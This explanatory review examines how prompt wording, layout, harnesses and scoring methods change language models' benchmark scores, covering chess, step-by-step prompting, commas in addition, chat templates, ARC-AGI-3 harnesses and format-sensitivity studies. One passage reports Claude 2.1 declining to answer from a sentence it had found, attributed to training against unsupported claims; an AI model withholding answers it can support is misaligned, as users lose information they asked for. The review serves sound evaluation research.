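Most ratings of newer models can't show whether the models still depend on how a position is written, because the ratings differ so much between tests. Cui and colleagues note that o3 won the 2025 chess tournament for language models at Kaggle Game Arena, a public competition, but that result only ranks o3 against the other entrants. ChessArena rates o3 at 1,948 and a player that moves at random at 1,524. The random player's rating is that high because the ratings come from games within a pool of mostly weak players.

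In LLM CHESS, o3 at low reasoning effort has a rating of 758 on the Chess.com scale. This is well below the 1,750 that Acher estimated for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, but the figure is odd because o3 scored 81.8% against the 250-rated level of Dragon, a chess engine with adjustable strength, and 71.9% against the 750-rated level. By the Elo formula, a player who scores 71.9% against a 750-rated opponent should score about 98% against a 250-rated one. Something other than the opponent's strength must have lowered o3's scores. One possible cause is timeouts, which counted as losses in these games and were common among OpenAI's reasoning models.

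The best evidence that newer models have caught up comes from Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen's *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (October 2026). They built a specialized chess model and compared it with general ones, each of which played 32 games against eight chess engines of different strengths. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 2,201, GPT-5.6 Sol 2,071 and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna 1,822.

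The prompt contained the FENs of earlier positions followed by the FEN of the current one, with no list of legal moves, so it looked nothing like a game record. Its instructions were to analyze the position in detail and then give the best move in UCI notation. The models used high reasoning effort. UCI notation evidently doesn't prevent strong play by a model that has enough skill and room to reason.

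These ratings are on the Lichess scale. Bhaskar and colleagues give the median Lichess rating as 2,730 for grandmasters and 2,470 for FIDE Masters, while FIDE awards those titles at 2,500 and 2,300. This suggests that Lichess ratings are roughly 200 points higher than FIDE ratings, at least for strong players. If the same gap holds at lower ratings, the FIDE equivalents would be about 2,000 for Gemini, 1,870 for Sol and 1,620 for Luna. Each model played only 32 games, so chance could also move Gemini's and Sol's ratings by about 180 points in either direction, and Luna's by more.

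Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore probably plays better than gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct did. Sol may well play better too, but Luna may not. The comparison is indirect because the models played different opponents and their ratings use different scales.

The models also played under very different conditions. Gemini and Sol could reason at length before every move, and a single game with Sol often cost more than $15. Acher paid $100 for 878 games, and in most of them gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct wrote its move immediately. ChessArena's Bullet mode is closer to Acher's conditions. In that mode, GPT-4.1 was rated 1,583 even with a list of legal moves, only 59 points above the random player. By the Elo formula, it should score about 58% against random moves. In Acher's test, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct scored 73% against random moves without a list of legal moves, even if every interrupted game counts as a loss.

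None of these studies had a newer model continue a bare PGN record. Kolasani and colleagues describe earlier tests with game records as relying on "idealized prompting conditions". That is a reasonable objection to using them to measure everyday performance, but a test of what a model can do should include those conditions. A direct test would give Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-4.1 the same games as FENs and as PGN records, each with and without reasoning. If the PGN record helps only without reasoning, then reasoning has largely replaced the format as the way to bring out the model's chess ability.

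## Which other abilities have appeared under one format and not another?

The best-known prompt change outside chess worked by giving models room to reason, which also helps newer models a lot at chess. Cases from other fields differ in how much of the higher score came from a skill the model already had, from an easier task, or from answers in a form the grader could recognize.

### "Let's think step by step"

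In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) tested text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned OpenAI model, on arithmetic word problems in two formats. The first format followed the question with the start of an answer, such as "The answer is", so the model had to produce a number immediately. The second followed the question with "Let's think step by step." After the model wrote out its reasoning, the researchers sent everything back with "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" added at the end to get a number. With the second format, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems.

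The added sentence helped only when it encouraged reasoning. Accuracy on MultiArith was 74.5% with "Let's think about this logically", 18.8% with "Don't think. Just feel." and 15.5% with "Abrakadabra!". The last two scores are about the same as with no added sentence.

None of these sentences contains any arithmetic, so the knowledge came from the model. But the second format also made the task easier by letting the model write intermediate steps. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token, and it can use the partial results it has written down in the next step. Eight solved examples that gave only the final answers raised the MultiArith score to 33.8%, while eight with written steps raised it to 93.0%. The experiment shows that the model could solve the problems when it wrote out the steps, but it doesn't show that the model could have given the right number immediately.

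Some of the apparent gains on other tasks come from how the answers were collected. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the model scored 12.7% without reasoning and 54.8% with it. Guessing would be right about half the time, so a lack of knowledge can't explain 12.7%. When Kojima and colleagues collected the answers with the plain words "The answer is", the score without reasoning was 54.3% and the gain disappeared. On a task about a coin that people may or may not flip, the same wording raised the score without reasoning from 12.8% to 53.8%, and reasoning still raised it further, to 87.8%.

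Most current models probably don't need the sentence. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) reports an attempt to replicate the effect on several models. The largest gain on any benchmark was 2.78%, which was not statistically significant. One possible reason is that chat models already wrote out their reasoning without being asked.

Some models still needed step-by-step prompting at that time. According to *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts* (2024), Llama2-13B solved 7% of a sample of GSM8K problems without it and 43% with it. Meta, which made the model, had reported 29% but had not published its prompts, so outsiders could only guess why the scores differed.

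Companies have since built the reasoning into their models, so users no longer have to ask for the intermediate steps, though the steps still matter. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the company trains its models to write private reasoning before they reply.

### One sentence at the start of Claude's reply

In November 2023, Gregory Kamradt published a test of Claude 2.1, an Anthropic model that could read about 500 pages at once. In a long collection of essays about startups, he hid a sentence saying that the best thing to do in San Francisco was to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. He then asked, "What is the most fun thing to do in San Francisco?" Claude often replied that the essays gave no definitive answer.

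Anthropic's *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1*, from December 2023, compares Kamradt's original prompt for this test with a version that also supplied the first words of Claude's reply, "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:". With those words added, the score rose from 27% to 98%.

Anthropic had evidence that Claude could already find the hidden sentence. When its researchers inserted a line declaring a "National Needle Hunting Day" into the text of a spending bill, Claude detected the line but tended not to treat the day as a real holiday. It readily answered a question about a sentence that belonged in the essays. Anthropic believes Claude held back on the inserted line because training meant to reduce false claims had taught it not to answer when a document didn't support the answer well enough.

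The new format probably brought out a skill the model already had, since the added words contain nothing about San Francisco and leave no room for lengthy reasoning. However, they change the task slightly. The original question asks for a fact, while the new opening asks only for the most relevant sentence. Someone reading a contract might want a model to be wary of a stray sentence about sandwiches, so some of the original 73% of failures were cautious answers that the test counted as wrong.

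Anthropic's report is less clear about ordinary questions. It says Claude answered the question about the original sentence correctly wherever that sentence appeared, but then presents 90–95% accuracy with the added words as an improvement.

Anthropic was still giving similar advice in 2024. Its documentation recommended having Claude extract quotes before it answers (Willison, 2024, *Long context prompting tips*). It also advised putting long documents first and the question last, which improved responses by up to 30% in Anthropic's tests. This advice dates from the Claude 3 models and doesn't show that later models would fail Kamradt's test without help. The problem seems to have been a side effect of how Anthropic trained one model, so there is little reason to expect it in current ones.

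### Commas in long numbers

Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, asked OpenAI's models to add numbers of seven to nine digits, written in two ways:

`8302080 + 3529456`

`8,302,080 + 3,529,456`

The tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 splits a long number into groups of three digits, starting from the left. Commas force it to start a new group at each comma, so the groups match the usual thousands and millions:

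| Format | First number | Second number | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without commas | 830 / 208 / 0 | 352 / 945 / 6 | 118 / 315 / 36 |
| With commas | 8 / 302 / 080 | 3 / 529 / 456 | 11 / 831 / 536 |

With commas, the model can get each group of the sum by adding the two groups with the same place values, plus any carry. Without commas, the first group of the sum (118) starts at the ten millions place, while the first groups of the two numbers being added (830 and 352) start at the millions place.

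Each prompt included eight solved examples in the same format. GPT-3.5 solved 68 of 90 problems (75.6%) without commas and 88 (97.8%) with them. GPT-4 solved 76 (84.4%) without commas and 89 (98.9%) with them.

Singh and Strouse checked two other explanations. Unusual separators such as "#" worked about as well as commas, which suggests that familiarity with commas from the training data was not the reason they helped. Separators that kept the groups counted from the left added just as many tokens but often made the results worse, so the extra computation from those tokens probably doesn't explain the improvement either.

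In a larger test with GPT-3.5, the two formats gave similar results when the sum had as many digits as the longer number. But in the 400 problems where the sum was longer than both numbers, the model got only 8.25% right without commas. Nearly all of its wrong answers had the first three digits right but the fourth, where the second token begins, wrong. With commas, it missed only 25 of all 1,300 problems, so it got at least 93.75% of those 400 right.

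This is the clearest example of a format bringing out an existing skill. Commas add no information about the sum and give the model no extra room to reason, and the grading program extracted the number from the reply in both formats. The commas may help by lining up the digits, but the model could also add them itself. When the examples showed it how to repeat the problem with commas before answering, it did nearly as well as when the commas were already there. Putting commas only in the answer helped less. GPT-4o's chess similarly improved when it repeated the earlier moves before choosing the next one.

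Whether the commas help a current model depends partly on its tokenizer. Models such as Llama 2, which give every digit its own token, have no groups of digits to misalign. Commas still helped GPT-4 Turbo, from November 2023, the newest model that Singh and Strouse tested. A current reasoning model can rewrite the numbers or add them digit by digit before it answers, so commas probably matter much less now. They could still matter when a model has to answer immediately.

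### Math questions without a chat template

A more recent case involves Qwen2.5-Math, a family of base models that Alibaba trained on large amounts of mathematics. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter models in four formats. The first was the question alone, and the second was Qwen's chat template with an instruction to reason step by step. The third, the "R1 template", describes a conversation in which an assistant puts its reasoning and its answer between separate tags. The fourth put four solved examples before the question, a traditional way to test base models.

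These are the average scores on five math benchmarks:

| Format | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 33.1% | 38.2% |
| Qwen's chat template | 24.2% | 26.5% |
| Four solved examples | 19.7% | 23.8% |
| R1 template | 7.9% | 0.0% |

The result is surprising because base models often respond poorly to bare questions, but the Qwen2.5 models attempted an answer every time. Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba trained them on texts in which each answer directly followed its question. The study's Llama and DeepSeek base models were more likely to answer with a template than without one, so removing the template is not a good idea for every model.

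The question alone worked best, and this can't be because it gave the model more help with the task, since the other formats added instructions or examples to the same question. The instructions may not have mattered much. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that meaningless placeholder text in the prompt improved the larger model's performance by 19.4%, more than any established prompt in the comparison.

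An existing skill therefore best explains most of the gap, but grading may also have contributed. The scores do not distinguish between wrong answers and answers that the grading program couldn't read. On the MATH-500 benchmark, the larger model solved 69.0% of the problems when given the question alone and 0.0% with the R1 template. A score of zero from such a capable model suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer.

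### What the template result did to claims about reinforcement learning

In early 2025, DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning alone had turned its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, into the reasoning model R1-Zero. Many researchers tried to reproduce this with Qwen2.5 models by rewarding correct answers. They often reported large gains, which seemed to show that the training had taught the models to reason.

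Liu and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen2.5-Math model with three of the formats. With a suitable set of practice questions, it reached about 40% in each. From the starting scores in the table, that is a gain of about 32 points with the R1 template, 16 with Qwen's template and 7 with the question alone. A researcher who used only the R1 template would credit reinforcement learning with all 32 points, although the untrained model could gain about 25 of them if given the question alone.

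Other results in the study suggest that the training mostly strengthened existing skills. With Qwen's template, practice on grade-school problems nearly doubled the model's accuracy on much harder tests, and problems that easy are unlikely to have taught it new methods. A general Llama base model gained very little from the same kind of training unless the researchers first trained it on more mathematical text. DeepSeek-V3-Base already wrote remarks such as "Wait, I'm overthinking" before any reinforcement learning, though others had taken them as a sign that this training taught the model to check its work.

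Chandak, Goel and Prabhu made a related criticism of several papers on reinforcement learning. They argued that a trained model should at least beat the original model when the original is given a few solved examples or asked to reason, since neither requires training. In several of the papers, the trained model did not beat a properly tested original.

Despite these criticisms, reinforcement learning produced a gain of 7 points even when Liu and colleagues started from the best format. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) warns that Qwen2.5 models may not represent base models in general, because their training data included so much synthetic text that they already follow instructions and reflect on their answers.

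### Skill or memory?

Even training with random rewards, which give a model no information about whether its answers are right, can improve its accuracy. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, reports that such training raised the larger Qwen2.5-Math model's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Removing Qwen's chat template raised the same model's score by 18.4 points in the tests by Liu and colleagues. The studies used different prompts, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but random rewards and a better format may have brought out much the same ability.

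The model's gains from random rewards may have come from memorized problems rather than mathematical skill. When researchers gave it the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reconstructed 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, so it had evidently seen many of them in training. The gains also largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer competition. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that this kind of training makes the model retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. A prompt format that resembles the model's training text could have the same effect.

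*Checking the Checkers* describes two other explanations. The training algorithm may amplify a habit of reasoning in computer code, which happens to suit Qwen, or strong models may benefit more. According to the review, the question is still open.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) used random rewards to find out what a model can do without being taught. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the math questions with strings of random tokens and trained a version of OLMo-2, an open model, on these strings in two formats. One format kept an instruction to solve the math problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line. The other had only the random tokens. Accuracy on real problems outside the training set rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% after 500 training steps with the instruction, but the outcome was sharply different without it.

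The training contained neither real problems nor correct rewards, so it can hardly have taught the model mathematics. It may have made the model more likely to reason in writing, or to put its answer where the grading program looked for it. Either would mean that the initial 20.5% score greatly understated what the model could do. But this method reveals a hidden skill through training rather than through format alone.

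### Memory between moves in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions. A model must work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it takes compared with human players. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports tests of OpenAI's newest model with two different harnesses. A harness is the software that builds the prompts and manages the model's memory.

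In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests. When the conversation gets too long, this harness condenses the earlier part, using a feature called compaction.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
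| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The usual comparison of 62.7% with 99.9% uses the best score from each harness, but those scores come from different effort levels. With both harnesses at maximum effort, the gap is 36 points. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning.

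OpenAI had seen a similar effect two months earlier with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose low score on the benchmark had puzzled the company. It found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of deleting messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

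The two harnesses differ in more than format because they give the model different information when it chooses an action. With the Provider Adapter, the model has access to earlier conclusions that it would otherwise have to write down or rediscover. The best explanation is therefore that the Provider Adapter makes the task easier, even though all the extra information comes from the model itself. To isolate the effect of format, a tester would have to give the model the same earlier reasoning in two layouts. ARC Prize can't read Astra's private reasoning, so it can't run this test.

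Both harnesses measure something useful. OpenAI argues that tests should use the same settings as its products because it trains its models to work with those settings. The company has an interest in high scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra confirm that the settings affect scores. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because that harness treats all providers' models alike, and because ARC Prize believes a fully general AI should be able to solve the games under those conditions.

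Comparing scores from different harnesses can exaggerate progress. TNW notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra's best score with that harness was 62.7%, still a very large improvement.

### How rare is the strict case?

Format alone can explain the difference between failure and strong performance only if both prompts contain the same information, allow the same amount of work before the answer and are graded equally fairly. Only the long addition problems clearly meet these conditions, and only when the answer has more digits than either number being added. Across all the addition problems, GPT-3.5 already solved about three quarters without commas.

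Claude 2.1 is nearly a clean example of an ability that appears under one format and not another, but the added words changed what it had to answer as well as how it had to answer. Qwen2.5-Math might qualify if someone repeated the comparison on new problems and checked the unreadable answers by hand. The chess result is not a clean example either, because most of the chat models that played badly had different parameters from gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

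Format alone therefore seems to reveal a whole skill only rarely, at least in well-documented cases. Much more often, a new prompt changes the layout and also gives the model room to reason, more memory or clearer instructions about the answer. But known cases can't show how often models have such hidden skills, because people mostly publish the formats that work, and if nobody has tried the format that reveals a skill, the model appears to lack it.

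## How far do scores move with wording and layout, and is the movement real?

Some researchers have looked for format effects by writing the same test in many formats and comparing a model's scores. Early studies, on models released between 2019 and 2023, found that a colon or a different order of examples could change accuracy by tens of percentage points. Later work traced much of this change to how testers scored the answers. For the strongest models of 2025 and 2026, ordinary changes in wording or layout usually lower scores by a few points at most.

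### A colon, a space or a capital letter

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, studied formatting changes so small that most people would not think they changed the test. They took 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks and wrote a grammar, a set of rules that generates many formats with the same meaning as a task's original format.

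The grammar's basic unit is a field, which has a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. A format joins several fields with a space, a line break or some other divider. The separators, dividers and capitalization can vary, and so can the labels in a list of options (A, 1 or i) and the brackets around them. The wording of the descriptors stays the same. Separators that match in the original format must change together. Other rules exclude layouts that no one would write, such as fields that share a line but have line breaks inside them.

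Each prompt contained an instruction, one or five solved examples in the chosen format, and a question in the same format with the answer left blank. The examples and their order stayed the same, so only the format varied.

These are three pairs of formats that made a large difference. The braces show where the text goes.

| What changed | First format | Second format | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
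| Capital letters | `COMMENT: {} ANSWER: {}` | `comment: {} answer: {}` | 61.4% → 71.4% |
| A space after the colons | `Passage::{} Answer::{}` | `Passage:: {} Answer:: {}` | 7.6% → 63.8% |
| A space instead of a colon | `passage:{}` and `answer:{}` on separate lines | `passage {}` and `answer {}` on separate lines | 4.3% → 82.6% |

Most small changes matter far less than these. When Sclar and colleagues sampled single changes at random, 11% of them moved accuracy by 5 points or more.

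They usually scored answers by probability ranking, which counts a question as correct if the model gives the right answer a higher probability than any other allowed answer. The model therefore can't fail by giving an answer in the wrong form. In the last row, it had to decide whether a passage concerned gender, profession, race or religion. Random guessing would be right about 25% of the time, so ignorance alone can't explain a score of 4.3%. The model was probably giving almost every passage the same rare label.

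### Searching 320 formats on a budget

A model's performance spread on a task is the gap between its best and worst formats:

spread = highest accuracy − lowest accuracy

Measuring the exact gap between the best and worst of 320 formats, with 1,000 questions per format, takes 320,000 answers. FormatSpread, a search algorithm by Sclar and colleagues, estimates the gap from a fixed number of answers by mostly testing the formats that look best or worst.

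The algorithm treats the formats like slot machines with unknown payout rates. For each format, it keeps a probability distribution over the true accuracy θ:

θ ~ Beta(α + S, β + N − S)

Here N is the number of questions tried with that format so far, and S is the number answered correctly. α and β express a first guess based on the original format's accuracy. If the original format scored 75%, every format starts with α = 15 and β = 5, as if the model had already answered 15 of 20 questions correctly. If a format then gets 10 of its first 20 real questions right, its distribution becomes Beta(25, 15), with an average of 62.5%.

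In each round, the algorithm draws one random value from every format's distribution and tests the format with the highest draw on a new batch of questions. This method, called Thompson sampling, tests formats that have scored well more often, but it still sometimes tests uncertain formats because their draws vary widely. After using half of its budget, the algorithm switches to testing the format with the lowest draw, keeping the distributions it has already updated. With 51,200 answers, its estimate came within 1 point of the true spread, compared with within 4 points when the same number of answers was divided equally among the formats.

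Sclar and colleagues tested only 10 formats per task and found a median spread of 7.5 points across models and numbers of examples. They then searched 320 formats for two models. GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.2. Llama-2-70B, given one solved example, had a median of 17.1 and a maximum of 87.6. The spread of up to 76 points in the paper's summary is for Llama-2-13B and is not the largest in the paper.

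The maximum spread comes from the most extreme of 53 tasks, so the median is a better guide to a typical task. For half the tasks, GPT-3.5's best and worst formats out of 320 were no more than 6.4 points apart. The measured spread can also only grow as testers try more formats. Sclar and colleagues expected about 17% of tasks to gain at least 5 points of spread when the number of formats rose from 10 to 20. Llama-2-70B's higher maximum therefore doesn't show that it was more sensitive than the 13B model.

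The 87.6-point spread comes from a two-choice task where the best format scored 92% and the worst 4%. Random guessing would score about 50%, so with the worst format the model must have been able to tell the options apart and was choosing the wrong one, unless nearly all the correct answers had the same label.

No format was good for every model. When one format beat another on Llama-2-7B, it also did so on Llama-2-13B only 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Small improvements did not add up either. When Sclar and colleagues changed one feature of a format and then another, accuracy rose both times or fell both times in only about a third of cases, as would happen if the three scores were in random order.

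### The order of examples

Sclar and colleagues held the solved examples fixed because earlier work had shown that their order matters too. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-2 and GPT-3 models four short movie reviews labeled as positive or negative, followed by another review to label. Of the 24 possible orders of the four examples, some gave more than 85% accuracy and others gave about 50%, no better than guessing.

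Larger models varied less on this task. The largest GPT-2 model averaged 66.8% with a standard deviation of 10.8 points, and the largest GPT-3 model averaged 93.9% with a standard deviation of 0.6. But the same GPT-3 model had a standard deviation of 7.3 points when telling subjective sentences from objective ones. More examples raised accuracy but did not reliably reduce the variation.

An order of examples that was good for one model could be useless for another. One order gave 88.7% with the largest GPT-2 model and 51.6% with the next smaller one. *Order Matters* (2025), a later study that compares the choice of examples with their order, also found it difficult to identify orders that work everywhere.

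Lu and colleagues looked at the failures and found that most of the bad orders made the model choose one label far too often. Calibration is a way to correct this bias by adjusting the model's probabilities. One simple method is to see how probable each label is when the question is blank, and then divide by that probability:

adjusted score = P(label | question) / P(label | blank question)

Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.7 and "negative" 0.3 before it has seen any review, then 0.6 and 0.4 for a real review. The unadjusted answer is "positive". Calibration divides each new probability by the original one, which gives 0.6/0.7 = 0.86 for "positive" and 0.4/0.3 = 1.33 for "negative". The answer becomes "negative" because the review lowered the probability of "positive" and raised that of "negative".

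*Calibrate Before Use* (2021) reports that calibration raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy on AG News, where the model sorts news articles by topic, from 43.9% to 73.9% without any solved examples in the prompt. Calibration changes neither the model nor the prompt, so the information needed for the 30-point gain must already have been in the model's probabilities. On RTE, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy stayed at 57.8%. Lu and colleagues found that calibration raised accuracy a great deal but left large differences between orderings of the solved examples.

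### When two models swap places

Even a moderate spread can change which of two models looks better. Here is an invented example with two formats:

| | Format 1 | Format 2 | Mean | Maximum | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 50% | 65% | 80% | 30 points |
| Model B | 70% | 72% | 71% | 72% | 2 points |

Model A scores higher with format 1 and model B with format 2. B has the higher mean, so it is the better choice if users will write their own prompts. A is better for a developer who can fix the format, because its maximum is higher. The maximum is also more relevant to what a model is able to do.

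In *State of What Art?* (2024), Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues found many real cases like this. They had GPT-3.5 write new versions of the instructions for 25 tasks and removed the faulty ones by hand, which left roughly 175 to 240 versions per task. They tested up to 16 openly available models with each version. In one task, the model T0pp ranked first with one instruction and ninth with another.

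Kendall's W measures agreement between the model rankings produced by different instructions. It is 1 if every instruction puts the models in the same order and close to 0 if the orders have nothing in common. For ten simple language tasks, such as writing a word without a given letter, W was between 0.27 and 0.54. For 15 harder tasks, mostly reasoning problems, it was between 0.63 and 0.87.

Ranking models by their average score across instructions also produced different winners from ranking them by their best score. On a rhyming task, Falcon-Instruct-7B tied for first place with 74% when each model used its best instruction, but it averaged only 17% across all the instructions.

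Some of the changes were as small as those in FormatSpread. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 got 8% right when asked `Which word is a rhyme for "{query}", "{word1}" or "{word2}"?` and 85% when a colon replaced the comma. Since the two possible answers are in the question, 8% is again far worse than guessing. The model may have given replies other than the two words, or the scoring program may have rejected its replies.

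Luck accounts for part of these differences, because each score came from only 100 questions. If a model's true accuracy were 50% with all 200 instructions, each score would have a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of 200 independent scores would then be about 64% and the worst about 36%, a spread of nearly 30 points with no real effect. The most dramatic changes in ranking were also selected from more than 15,000 possible pairs of instructions per task. But luck doesn't explain everything, since the differences between instructions were statistically significant in 21 of the 25 tasks.

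### How much of the movement comes from scoring?

The main objection to these results is that the scores may change much more than the quality of the answers does. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Flaw or Artifact?* that most earlier studies used rigid scoring methods, which can mark a correct answer as wrong if it isn't in the expected form.

They tested seven instruction-tuned models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 2 9B, Ministral 8B, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They used 12 prompt templates for each of six benchmarks, with different wording, option labels or requests for the answer. They scored the results in two ways.

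The first was the usual automatic method for each benchmark. For multiple-choice questions, this was likelihood scoring, which compares the probabilities of the options and ignores what the model would write. This can be unreliable when a template specifies a reply format. One of the 12 templates instructs the model to answer in the form "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that follows this instruction will begin with "I", so the software may be comparing continuations that the model would not write at that point.

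The second method was to let the model reply and have another language model, usually Gemini 2.0 Flash, judge whether the reply matched the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates with likelihood scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was about 0.5 points. (The paper gives the judged range as 0.17, or 17 points, which is impossible with such a small standard deviation and is probably a misprint.)

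The results also suggest that improvements in newer models don't fully explain the smaller variation in scores under the judge. When the judge replaced likelihood scoring, the standard deviation for Llama-2-7B-Chat, a 2023 model, fell from 14.1 points to 1.8, and its average accuracy rose from 37.1% to 55.9%.

A language model can misjudge answers too, so Hua and colleagues had three students check a sample of 50 questions per benchmark, each with replies to all 12 templates. The students mostly agreed with the judge. Their ratings also show how often a template changed whether the answer was right. The table compares this with the agreement between model rankings, where 1 means that every template gave the same ranking:

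| Benchmark | Ranking agreement: automatic scoring → judge | Questions with the same result in all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 → 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 → 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 → 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 → 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 → 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | No automatic score; 0.81 with the judge | 88% |

(For NarrativeQA, the paper's text gives the first figure as 0.40 instead of 0.59.) MATH is the exception, and it supports the objection. Its automatic scoring already recognizes different ways of writing the same mathematical answer, so the judge had little sensitivity to remove.

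The judge made averages and rankings much more stable, but the last column shows that some sensitivity remained. Across all six benchmarks, 27% of the sampled questions had at least one template that changed the result. The average can stay the same if a new template corrects about as many answers as it makes wrong. The rate was highest on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. Gemma 2, the model used in that check, was probably guessing at many of them, so a new template may just have produced a new guess.

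The objection also fits the results of Sclar and colleagues. They repeated their tests with exact prefix matching, a stricter method in which the model writes a reply that counts as correct only if it begins with the right answer. The median spread rose to between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model. Formats with low scores also tended to be the ones where the model gave no valid answer. For the Falcon models, the correlation between accuracy and the rate of valid answers was at least 0.93.

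In one case, the scoring method reversed which format was better. On the stereotype task, accuracy with probability ranking was 4.3% for `passage:{}` and 82.6% for `passage {}`, but with exact prefix matching it was 61.2% and 33.2%. If both tests used the same model, as seems likely, it usually wrote the right answer with the format that had scored 4.3%. Most of the 78-point gap under probability ranking would then come from the scoring method.

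However, Hua and colleagues did not repeat these experiments with a judge. They tested only instruction-tuned models, using multiple-choice templates without solved examples, while most models in the FormatSpread study were base models. A solved example shows the model what an answer should look like, which makes a mismatch with likelihood scoring less likely. Their results are strong evidence that scoring exaggerated the sensitivity of chat models, but weaker evidence about base models.

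*Format Sensitivity Index* (2026), a more recent study of instruction-tuned models, reached a similar conclusion. It compared four models on seven tasks, with five layouts around each question and 140,000 replies in total. The researchers padded the prompts to the same number of characters so that length would not affect the comparison. Differences in accuracy depended strongly on whether the software could read an answer from the reply, and some models were much more sensitive to layout than others. An unreadable reply is not evidence that the model didn't know the answer, though it can still be a problem for a company whose software needs to read it.

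### Models from 2025 and 2026

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found in *Brittlebench* that recent models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, are still sensitive to changes in the prompt. They made four kinds of changes to six multiple-choice benchmarks. The first damaged the words with typos, missing or extra spaces, and splits. The second added spaces, line breaks or quotation marks around the prompt. The third added material such as a persona or an emotional phrase, and the fourth paraphrased the question.

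The table shows how many points each model lost with the worst change of each kind, averaged over the six benchmarks:

| Model | Typos and spacing | Padding around the prompt | Added material | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
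| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Typos hurt every model, but they are the least relevant change here because reading damaged text is an extra task, even though the researchers' checks found that almost all the damaged questions were still answerable. The padding and paraphrase columns show changes closer to those Sclar and Mizrahi studied. Claude lost less than 2 points in each. The smallest Llama model lost over 21 points from padding but nothing from paraphrasing.

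GPT-5 lost 5.7 points from paraphrasing, while no other model in the table lost even 1 point. Part of that loss may be chance, because Romanou and colleagues ran each test only once and so could not separate the effect of the prompt from the model's ordinary randomness. The losses also look larger than typical because they come from the worst change of each kind. The models had to reply with an answer letter, so some of the loss could also come from replies in the wrong form.

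The paper's more alarming figures need some care. Romanou and colleagues divide the variance in a model's results into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + variance within questions

The first part is large when the model always gets some questions right and others wrong. The second is large when the model's answer to the same question changes from right to wrong with the prompt. The second part was more than 25% of the total for the two commercial models and about half for most of the open models.

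The share can be large even when few answers change. Suppose that out of 100 questions, a model always gets 92 right and 2 wrong, and gets the other 6 right in half of the prompt versions. Its average accuracy is 95%, so the total variance is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. The 6 unstable questions contribute 0.06 × 0.25 = 0.015, which is 32% of the total. The share therefore tends to look high when a strong model takes an easy test.

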